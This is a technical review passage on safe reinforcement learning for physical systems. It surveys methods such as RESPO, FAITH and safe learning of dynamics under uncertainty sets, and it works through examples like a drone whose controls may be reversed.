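*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called RESPO. In states from which the agent can avoid every violation, RESPO maximises reward without allowing any. In other states, it minimises the discounted sum of violations. With random dynamics, few states belong clearly to one group, so RESPO weights the two aims by the estimated probability that even the safest policy would lead to a violation from each state. If that probability is 20 per cent, maximising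 reward has a weight of 80 per cent and minimising violations has a weight of 20 per cent.

An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), minimises the worst violation outside the feasible set, so after one bad violation an agent can commit any number of smaller ones without affecting its score. Ganai and colleagues prove that, with deterministic dynamics and a discount factor close enough to 1, minimising the total cost instead brings the agent back to the feasible set whenever some policy could. This is because an agent that never returns keeps incurring costs, while one that returns incurs only a finite number.

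How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the problem. Suppose an agent can either return after ten unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1, or stay out forever and be unsafe at only one step in 50. With a factor of 0.99, returning has a discounted cost of about 9.6 and staying out about 2.5, so the agent stays out. With a factor of 0.999, the discounted costs are about 10 and 20.5, so it returns. The experiments used 0.99.

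In one experiment, the agent controlled the acceleration of a point whose position and speed both had to stay within 5 units of zero. It started in a state that was safe but not feasible. The RESPO policy broke the limits and then returned to the feasible set, while the RCRL policy never returned. However, Ganai and colleagues had set the cost of every violation to 1. The highest cost from that start was therefore 1 under every policy, which gave RCRL nothing to learn from. RCRL might have done better if larger violations had had higher costs.

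They also compared RESPO with seven other safe learning methods on six standard simulated tasks, training each method five times. With HalfCheetah, a running robot, RESPO earned the highest reward of the safe methods and had no violations. In PointButton, where the agent must press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. In a drone task with random noise, a method that adjusts a penalty weight during training earned the most reward but had many more violations than RESPO, which had almost none.

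A further test supports using two aims. When Ganai and colleagues gave the penalty-weight method a violation budget of zero in every state, it had few violations but earned almost no reward. This is probably because the agent could not avoid every violation, so the weight on safety kept rising. RESPO depends on how fast it learns the failure probabilities, and making that learning ten times faster or slower cut the reward by about half.

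The last experiment had three requirements that could conflict. Two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time without touching the walls, while staying more than 0.5 metres apart and preferably within 0.8 metres of each other. RESPO ranked the requirements in that order. Its drones never hit a wall, but they briefly came too close together, and one moved out of range while it waited for the other. The drones hit the walls under three other methods, which could not rank the requirements. The comparison shows only one flight for each.

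RESPO does not let the user set a risk level. The user could compare its estimated failure probability with δ, but the estimate is discounted, so it understates the risk of late failures.

### Correcting actions instead of mixing aims

In RESPO, reward and safety still affect the same policy, and an update that helps one can harm the other. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using two networks. The task policy learns only from the reward and proposes an action. The filter changes that action if necessary before the robot carries it out.

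The filter relies on an estimate of each action's *peak harm*, meaning the deepest the agent will go into the failure set if it takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An action is acceptable if this estimate is zero or less. Training penalises the filter for the size of each correction and, much more heavily, for any predicted harm. When an acceptable action exists, the filter learns to pick one close to the one the task policy proposed. Otherwise, the harm penalty steers it towards the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, the task policy can achieve as much reward from any feasible state as the best policy that is always safe.

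The first test of FAITH used a point that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, with acceleration limited to 1, while the reward drew it towards targets 2 units away. The stopping-distance formula gives the exact feasible set. The starting position and velocity were chosen at random between −1 and 1, and 1 in 12 such starts is outside the feasible set. Of the 4,096 test runs, 350 started outside it, so no policy could have had an overall risk below about 8.5 per cent. From feasible starts, FAITH was safe on every run, and its return of −220.6 was close to the optimum of −219.4. From the infeasible starts, its average peak harm was 0.15, the lowest any policy could achieve.

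A simple penalty on violations matched that minimum harm when its weight was large enough. FAITH also depends on a weight, which is applied to predicted harm when the filter is trained. When Zhang and colleagues cut this weight to a quarter of its original value, the share of safe runs fell from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Halving or doubling the original weight made little difference to safety from feasible starts. In a standard task with a simulated car, where every start was feasible, FAITH was again safe on all runs, while every method they compared it with had some violations.

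The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of areas that stood for people. In one task it walked, and in the other it also received a push at the start. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with no filter and with a simpler filter that treats the robot as a single moving point. The table shows the simpler filter at its most cautious setting:

| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return | Pushed: average peak harm in runs where all methods failed |
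|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 | 0.253 |
| Simpler filter | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 | 0.172 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 | 0.153 |

When the robot walked, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return and failed on about two of 4,096 runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of failure is below about 0.16 per cent. A looser setting of the simpler filter gave almost the same return as FAITH but failed on about 12 runs.

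The results after a push are harder to judge. FAITH's lead over the simpler filter in safe runs is less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. More importantly, nobody knows the feasible set for this robot. FAITH's result is almost perfect if the pushes made failure unavoidable in 14 per cent of runs, but if failure was always avoidable, FAITH missed a safe response about one time in seven. Zhang and colleagues avoid describing the runs in which every method failed as infeasible.

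FAITH's low return after a push reflects its definition of safety, which counted a fall as safe if the robot did not enter a protected area. After a hard push, the robot therefore gave up its balance and fell away from the people. Each of those falls would have been a failure under the limits on height and lean that Mestres and colleagues set for the same model of robot.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of people. The robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but they did not measure a failure rate. They acknowledge that FAITH has no formal safety guarantee, because it discounts future harm, gives safety only a finite weight and learns its estimates imperfectly. FAITH also measures harm only by how far the robot enters a protected area, so it does not distinguish a hard blow from a light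 touch.

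## How unknown dynamics make a small safe set infeasible

An agent that knows nothing about the dynamics cannot prove that any first action is safe. For every action, some conceivable dynamics lead straight to failure, and the agent has no observations yet to rule them out. Raising a drone's throttle might lift it gently or throw it into the ceiling, and leaving the throttle alone might let it drop. An agent that knew the dynamics could work out which actions are safe before taking any.

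*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) gives the learner an *uncertainty set*, which contains all the dynamics the learner cannot yet rule out. For a drone carrying a parcel of unknown weight, the set might contain the dynamics for every weight from zero to two kilograms. Each observation removes the dynamics that contradict it, so the set never grows. If the set contains the drone's true dynamics, a guarantee that holds for everything in the set also holds for the real drone.

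The uncertainty set has to limit how strongly the system can react. Ahmadi and colleagues show that knowing the system has a simple form is not enough. In a linear system, the next state is the current state multiplied by a matrix. Even if the learner knows that this matrix has rank one, about the simplest form a nonzero matrix can have, for any two nonzero states there is a rank-one matrix that takes the first to the second in one step.

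With an uncertainty set, the chance constraint requires one policy that keeps the probability of failure at or below δ under every dynamics in the set. This is stricter than limiting the risk averaged over the agent's beliefs. The policy may adapt to what the agent observes, but the agent must choose its first action before observing anything. The problem can therefore be infeasible even if it is feasible for each possible dynamics alone.

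### Controls that may be reversed

Suppose a technician may have connected a drone's sideways control the wrong way round. Let x be the drone's distance from the middle of a corridor, in metres, and suppose that

x′ = 2x + bu

where x′ is the position at the next step and u is the agent's command, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The number b is +1 if the connections are right and −1 if they are reversed. There are no gusts. The drone starts at 0.4, and the safe set is every position within 0.6 of the middle.

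An agent that knew b would have no difficulty. With no command, the drone would move to 0.8. A command of −0.8 if b is +1, or 0.8 if b is −1, would bring it exactly to the middle, where it could stay for ever. The agent's problem is that the two cases require opposite commands:

| Safe set | Safe first commands if b = +1 | Safe first commands if b = −1 | Safe in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.6 of the middle | −1 to −0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | None |
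| Within 1 of the middle | −1 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

In the narrower safe set, every policy has at least a 50 per cent chance of failure under one value of b:

1. Let p be the probability that the policy's first command is −0.2 or lower, and q the probability that it is 0.2 or higher.
2. No command is both, so p + q is at most 1, and p and q cannot both be above 0.5.
3. The first step is safe with probability p if b is +1 and with probability q if b is −1. Under at least one value of b, the drone therefore leaves the safe set with a probability of at least 0.5.

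Memory and computing power don't help, because the failure comes before the first observation. The best the agent can do is choose −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, which fails half the time, so even a risk limit of 49 per cent is infeasible. More unknowns raise the minimum risk. If the drone has the same problem in two directions, there are four possible sets of connections, and no first command is safe for more than one of them. Every policy then has at least a 75 per cent chance of failure in at least one of the four cases.

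If the safe set extends to 1 metre, the agent can learn b safely. A command of 0.1 takes the drone to 0.9 if b is +1 and to 0.7 if b is −1. Both positions are safe, and the agent then knows which way to steer. From 0.9, three commands of −1 bring the drone to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2, and one smaller command brings it to the middle.

The agent must run this test at once. A first command of zero is also safe in both cases, but it takes the drone to 0.8, where the agent needs a command of at least 0.6 in the right direction and still doesn't know which direction that is.

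Not knowing b halves the feasible set. In the narrower corridor, an agent that knows b can start anywhere within 0.6 of the middle, but one that doesn't must start less than 0.3 away. In the wider corridor, the limits are 1 and 0.5. Widening the corridor further makes no difference over a long run, because the controls are too weak to bring the drone back from beyond 1.

Gusts make the test harder because the command's effect must be distinguishable from theirs. Suppose a gust can move the drone by up to 0.05 at each step. A test command of 0.06 is then enough to identify b with certainty, and the drone goes no further than 0.91, from which it can recover. If gusts can reach 0.1, the test command must be larger than 0.1, and the drone could end up beyond 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, outside the safe set. Staying in the 1-metre corridor without risk is therefore feasible with gusts of up to 0.05,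 but not with gusts of up to 0.1.

### Learning safely, one start at a time

Ahmadi and colleagues define safe learning for a system that runs by itself, or under a fixed policy. The learner chooses a starting state, watches the system for T steps, and then chooses a new starting state. Safe learning is possible if the learner can choose a sequence of starts that meets two conditions:

- **Safety:** from each start, every dynamics still in the uncertainty set keeps the system in the safe set for T steps.
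- **Learning:** after the last run, every dynamics still in the uncertainty set predicts the next state to within a chosen accuracy, from every state that is truly safe for T steps.

One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. Two quantities, x and y, must both stay between 1 and 3. At each step,

x′ = px + qy

y′ = rx + sy

The learner knows only that p and s are between 1 and 2, and that q and r are between 0 and 1. The true values are p = 1, q = 0, r = 1 and s = 1.

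At first, the only safe start is x = 1, y = 1. From there, neither quantity can exceed 2 + 1 = 3, but from any higher start one of them might. The run from (1, 1) leads to (1, 2), so p + q = 1 and r + s = 2. Given the known ranges, p must be 1 and q must be 0, but r could still be anything from 0 to 1, with s = 2 − r. The learner can now start safely from (2, 1), because the next value of y will be 2r + s = 2 + r, which cannot exceed 3. That value is 3, so r and s are both 1, and the learner knows all four values after two runs. A learner that had to choose all its starts in advance could only have repeated (1, 1).

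The outcome can depend on the true dynamics. If p had been 2 and q had been 1, the first run would have taken x to 3 and revealed both values. But every other permitted start would then have taken x above 3. If r + s had again been 2, the learner could never have determined r and s individually without leaving the safe set. It could not have known this before the first run.

It also depends on the size of the safe set. If the upper limit were 2.9 instead of 3, there would be no safe start. With any limit above 3, the learner could use two different starts from the beginning and work out all four numbers, whatever they were. This assumes exact measurements, because two starts very close together give nearly the same result.

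For linear systems with n variables, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either learns the dynamics or proves that safe learning is impossible. It requires the safe set and the uncertainty set to have flat sides, so that each step is a linear programme:

1. Compute all the starts that are safe for one step under every matrix left in the uncertainty set.
2. Choose the cheapest of these, if some starts cost more than others. If the result would follow from earlier runs, mix in a little of another safe start whose result would be new.
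3. Run the system for one step and remove every matrix that contradicts the result.
4. Repeat until only one matrix is left. If no safe start would give new information, report that safe learning is impossible.

The algorithm needs at most n runs, because n independent starts determine an n-by-n matrix. Unless the true matrix lies on the edge of the uncertainty set, even a learner that ignored safety would need n runs. The proof of impossibility is also reliable, because if every safe start is a linear combination of starts already tried, the learner can predict their results by linearity, and no further safe run can shrink the uncertainty set or add a safe start.

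Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the algorithm on systems with four variables, each of which had to stay between −1 and 1. Each of the matrix's 16 entries could be anything from −4 to 4. Before the first run, a start is known to be safe only if the absolute values of its four variables sum to at most 0.25. Such starts fill only about one part in 6,000 of the safe set. The algorithm still learned the exact matrix in four runs in all 100 random cases. As it learned more, it could also use lower-cost starts. Its average total cost was −1.22, against −0.77 for a method that chose every start in advance (lower is better).

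Longer runs give more information per start, but fewer starts are safe. About n/2 starts are usually enough to learn the dynamics with two-step runs, and one is usually enough with endless runs. But if safe learning is impossible with one-step runs, it is also impossible with longer ones.

A small increase in uncertainty about the dynamics can eliminate almost every starting state that is safe for ever. Ahmadi and colleagues show this for a system with two variables and a small unknown nonlinear term. When that term was limited to 4 per cent of the state's distance from zero at each step, a region of starting states was safe. At 6 per cent, only zero was safe. In one case allowed by the 6 per cent limit, the rest of the dynamics shrinks the state by 5 per cent a step, while the unknown term adds back 5.5 per cent of the state's size at the start of the step. The state then grows by 0.5 per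 cent a step and eventually leaves any bounded safe set, so widening the set cannot help.

The main practical limitation of this approach is that the learner must be able to choose where each run starts. Ahmadi and colleagues extend their one-step results to systems with controls, where the learner picks a start and a command together. Under that definition, the learner can handle even the narrow corridor with reversed controls, because it can put the drone in the middle and send a small command. If the drone is already flying at 0.4, the learner can't choose the start.

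### How much the agent must know in advance

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study an agent that learns during a single continuous run. Its position follows

x′ = ax + bu + w

where w is a random gust, and the agent knows only a range for a and a range for b. It must keep the position it expects at the next step between two limits. They call the initial uncertainty set feasible if a single policy, which may adapt as it learns, can keep to the limits for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever a and b are within their ranges. The drone with possibly reversed controls fails this test, although each of its two possible dynamics passes separately.

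For gusts of limited strength, Schiffer and Janson also work out how much uncertainty the agent can afford. Suppose the safe set is every position within r of the centre and no gust moves the drone by more than W. The agent picks any a and b from the ranges and steers for the centre as if they were correct. Let e be the width of the wider range, a_max the largest possible a and b_min the smallest possible b, which must be above zero. From a position x, the drone misses the centre by at most

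e × (1 + a_max/b_min) × |x|

before the gust is added. The distance |x| can be as large as r, and the miss plus the gust must not exceed r. This gives the condition

e ≤ (r − W) / (r × (1 + a_max/b_min))

apart from a small allowance for test commands, which shrinks as the run gets longer. For example, suppose that gusts can move the drone by up to 20 centimetres and that a_max and b_min are both 1:

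| Half-width of the safe set, r | Largest width of the ranges for a and b |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0 |
| 22 cm | 0.05 |
| 25 cm | 0.1 |
| 40 cm | 0.25 |
| 1 m | 0.4 |

In a corridor extending 1 metre on each side, the agent can start with only a rough idea of how the drone responds. At 22 centimetres, it needs estimates of a and b accurate to within about 5 per cent before takeoff, and at 20 centimetres it needs their exact values. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a better policy might tolerate somewhat wider ranges.

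If gusts have no maximum, the agent has to stay further from the walls. Schiffer and Janson derive this margin from the risk level δ, which they divide equally among the steps and between the two walls. For normally distributed gusts with standard deviation σ, 100 steps and a one per cent risk, the margin is 3.89σ, the same as for a drone with known dynamics.

Uncertainty about a and b adds a second margin. If each estimate may be wrong by up to ε, the agent's prediction of its next position may be wrong by up to ε × (|x| + |u|). For a drone 20 centimetres from the centre that makes a correction of u = 20, an ε of 0.1 adds 4 centimetres. This margin shrinks as the agent collects data, so a corridor that is too narrow at first can become wide enough later. The margin for gusts stays the same.

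Schiffer and Janson's algorithm starts with a known safe policy and adds small random commands to see how the system responds. It then repeatedly estimates a and b, calculates the best policy for the estimates, and changes any command that could break the limits for some a and b within the margin of error. The initial policy must leave a little room for the random commands. They argue that this assumption is only slightly stronger than assuming that the problem is feasible and the agent knows a feasible policy.

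*Regret* is the extra cost of having to learn a and b, compared with the best policy in a chosen family that knows them from the start. The cost increases with distance from the centre and with the size of the corrections. Over T steps, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from choosing how long to test. Testing for n steps adds about n to the cost and leaves an error of about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n over the rest of the run. The total, n + T/√n, is lowest when n is about T^(2/3).

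When the gusts are large compared with the distance between the limits, regret grows only as √T. For a million steps, that is about 1,000 units instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Regret grows more slowly because staying within the limits makes the agent learn faster. If each command were a fixed multiple of the position, u = −Kx, the agent could learn only a − bK from the data. Strong gusts often force it to depart from such a rule to stay within the limits, and these departures let it estimate a and b separately.

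Safe learning loses little performance over a long run, but only if the problem was feasible at the start. The proofs cover systems with one position and one control, though Schiffer and Janson expect the T^(2/3) result to extend to higher dimensions.

### Regaining feasibility before the boundary

An agent may also have no provably safe action while it is still some distance from the failure set. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning the dynamics while that distance remains. The method describes the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. For a car following another, h is the gap between them minus 1.8 times the following car's speed. An action counts as safe if h does not fall too fast, and the permitted rate of fall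 decreases as h approaches zero.

The agent learns to predict how each action will change h and attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Normally, it takes only actions that would be safe even if the prediction were wrong by the whole margin. At first the margins are so wide that no action passes. The agent then takes the action that would be best if the prediction were too pessimistic by the whole margin, whereas other methods would switch to a backup controller. Either the action works well and the car moves away from the boundary, or the agent learns that the action is worse than this optimistic estimate, and its margins shrink.

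The agent must collect enough observations before it could reach the boundary. It knows a maximum speed at which its state can change, so it can calculate the shortest time in which it could get there. If that time is one second and the theory requires 1,000 observations, the agent takes one every millisecond. Capone and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 99 per cent, the agent will again have an action that passes the test before it reaches the boundary.

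This guarantee is consistent with the argument that an agent with no knowledge has no provably safe first action. Capone and colleagues require no model of the dynamics and no backup controller, but they assume that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree and that their speed is limited. They also assume that some action always keeps h from falling too fast, with a small margin. The dynamics that meet these assumptions in effect form an uncertainty set.

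The method also relies on very short actions. In the example of the reversed controls, a wrong command lasts a whole step, in which the drone's distance from the middle can more than double. If the agent could change its command ten times as often, the same physics would give

x′ = 1.072x + 0.072bu

for each of the shorter steps. From 0.4, even a full command of 1 would take the drone only to about 0.50 or 0.36. Both are within 0.6, so the agent could discover b safely in the corridor that was infeasible before.

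In simulations, Capone and colleagues let the agent update its action every 0.00001 seconds. For much of the first six seconds, no action passed the car's own safety test, but the car never left the safe set. A simulated drone with partly known dynamics regained feasibility after two seconds. They then ran 100 simulations from different starting points with less frequent measurements. At low measurement rates, the agent sometimes failed, though less often than one that tested random actions. A robot with a slow camera might get little protection from this method.

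### Exploring everything that is safe to explore

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) seek a stronger guarantee than regaining one safe action: that the agent will eventually learn enough to use nearly every safe policy within its reach. Their agent learns in one continuous run, without resets.

Prajapat and colleagues' agent starts in a small region where a known policy can keep it safe under all the dynamics in the uncertainty set. Each plan must avoid the failure set and end in that region under all of these dynamics, and under at least one of them it must also pass through a state where the agent's predictions are still poor. If the agent reaches that state, it learns from what happens. If it ends up somewhere else, its predictions along the way must have been wrong, and it learns from that instead. Lew and colleagues'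 robot also followed only plans that were safe for every possible payload, but Prajapat and colleagues add a proof that exploration will be thorough.

They prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent stays safe throughout and finishes exploring after a limited number of plans. Halving the permitted error in the learned dynamics raises that limit at least about fourfold. A second algorithm explores only where it might improve the reward, and its final policy is close to the best one that the guarantee covers. This result holds only if the agent already knows the dynamics well inside the starting region.

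The guarantee does not cover safe policies that the agent can reach only by way of unsafe ones. Suppose a robot could clear a ditch with a full leap but would fall in with any shorter one. If it starts from standing still, which is safe, and extends its abilities gradually, it may never learn the full leap. The guarantee also does not cover policies that pass too close to the failure set. The required distance has a lower limit that depends on the strength of the disturbances.

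This approach requires a known safe region, so it demands more than feasibility alone. With the reversed controls, the only such region is the exact middle of the corridor, because at any other position every command moves the drone further out under at least one value of b. Yet a drone that starts at 0.2 in the narrow corridor can discover b safely with a single small command.

### What each remedy gives up

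A user whose problem is infeasible can change the requirement or change the conditions under which the agent has to meet it. For the drone at 0.4 in the corridor of half-width 0.6, the options are:

| Remedy | Does it work here? | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Larger safe set | Yes, if it extends beyond 0.8 | The distance between permitted states and real harm |
| Higher risk level | Only at 50 per cent or more | Up to half of all flights |
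| Shorter horizon | No, because the first step is the dangerous one | Any guarantee after the horizon ends |
| Better prior data | Yes, if a test on the ground reveals b | Time, and the guarantee itself if the data are misleading |
| Different start | Yes, if it is less than 0.3 from the middle | The freedom to start elsewhere |
| Trusted backup controller | Only if it does not depend on the same connections | Reward, and perhaps the cost of extra equipment |

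Better data and a different start are usually the first remedies to try because they leave the user's safety requirement unchanged. A technician could hold the drone down, send one command and see which rotors speed up. Good prior knowledge also helps when fitting a model later. When Ahmadi and colleagues fitted a model to eight observations of a nonlinear system, its typical error was 0.26. Also requiring the model to agree with the initial uncertainty set reduced the error to 0.09. But if the uncertainty set leaves out the true dynamics, for example because the test used a different drone, every guarantee based on it is void.

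A backup controller also depends on prior knowledge. One that steers through the same connections needs the value of b, so switching to it while b is unknown would not prevent the failure. A tether that stops the drone at 0.5 would work for any value of b, though it would also prevent some useful flights.

Raising the accepted risk level does little when the difficulty comes from unknown dynamics. In the corridor, raising it from one per cent to 40 per cent would still leave no acceptable policy. It helps slightly more when the difficulty comes from random gusts. For the run of 100 steps with normally distributed gusts, raising the risk level from one per cent to ten would reduce the margin at each wall from 3.89σ to 3.29σ. With a σ of 5 centimetres, the user would accept ten times as many failures to gain 3 centimetres on each side.

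A shorter horizon can help if danger builds up slowly. If the state grows by 0.5 per cent a step, it takes about 139 steps to double, so a system that starts halfway to the boundary stays safe for 100 steps. But a short horizon can also hide a coming failure, as it did for the car whose planner checked only the next second. In the corridor of half-width 1, a first command of zero fully satisfies a one-step requirement, but the drone is then at 0.8 and the agent has no information about which way to steer.

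### Widening the safe set past real harm

Enlarging the safe set is the easiest remedy, because the user only has to change a number. Whether this is acceptable depends on what lies between the old and new boundaries. Suppose the corridor's walls are 1.2 metres from the middle and the user set the boundary at 0.6 metres to leave a generous margin. Moving the boundary to 1 metre gives up some of that margin but gives the agent room to test its controls. This does no harm unless the drone needed the extra space for something the user had not considered.

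Now suppose that the walls are at 0.6. If the user extends the safe set to 1, the problem becomes feasible and the agent sends its test command of 0.1. The drone's calculated position is 0.9 or 0.7, both inside the extended set, but it hits the wall in either case. Under the original safe set, an agent that tossed a coin would have crashed half the time. Extending the set raises the true risk of a crash to 100 per cent while lowering the calculated risk to zero.

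Capone and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. They suggest treating a slightly larger region as safe, so that some action always satisfies the safety condition with a margin, but they warn that entering the added strip must not be catastrophic. Anyone widening a safe set should apply the same test to every state they add. If any of those states would cause real harm and no other remedy is available, the drone should not fly.
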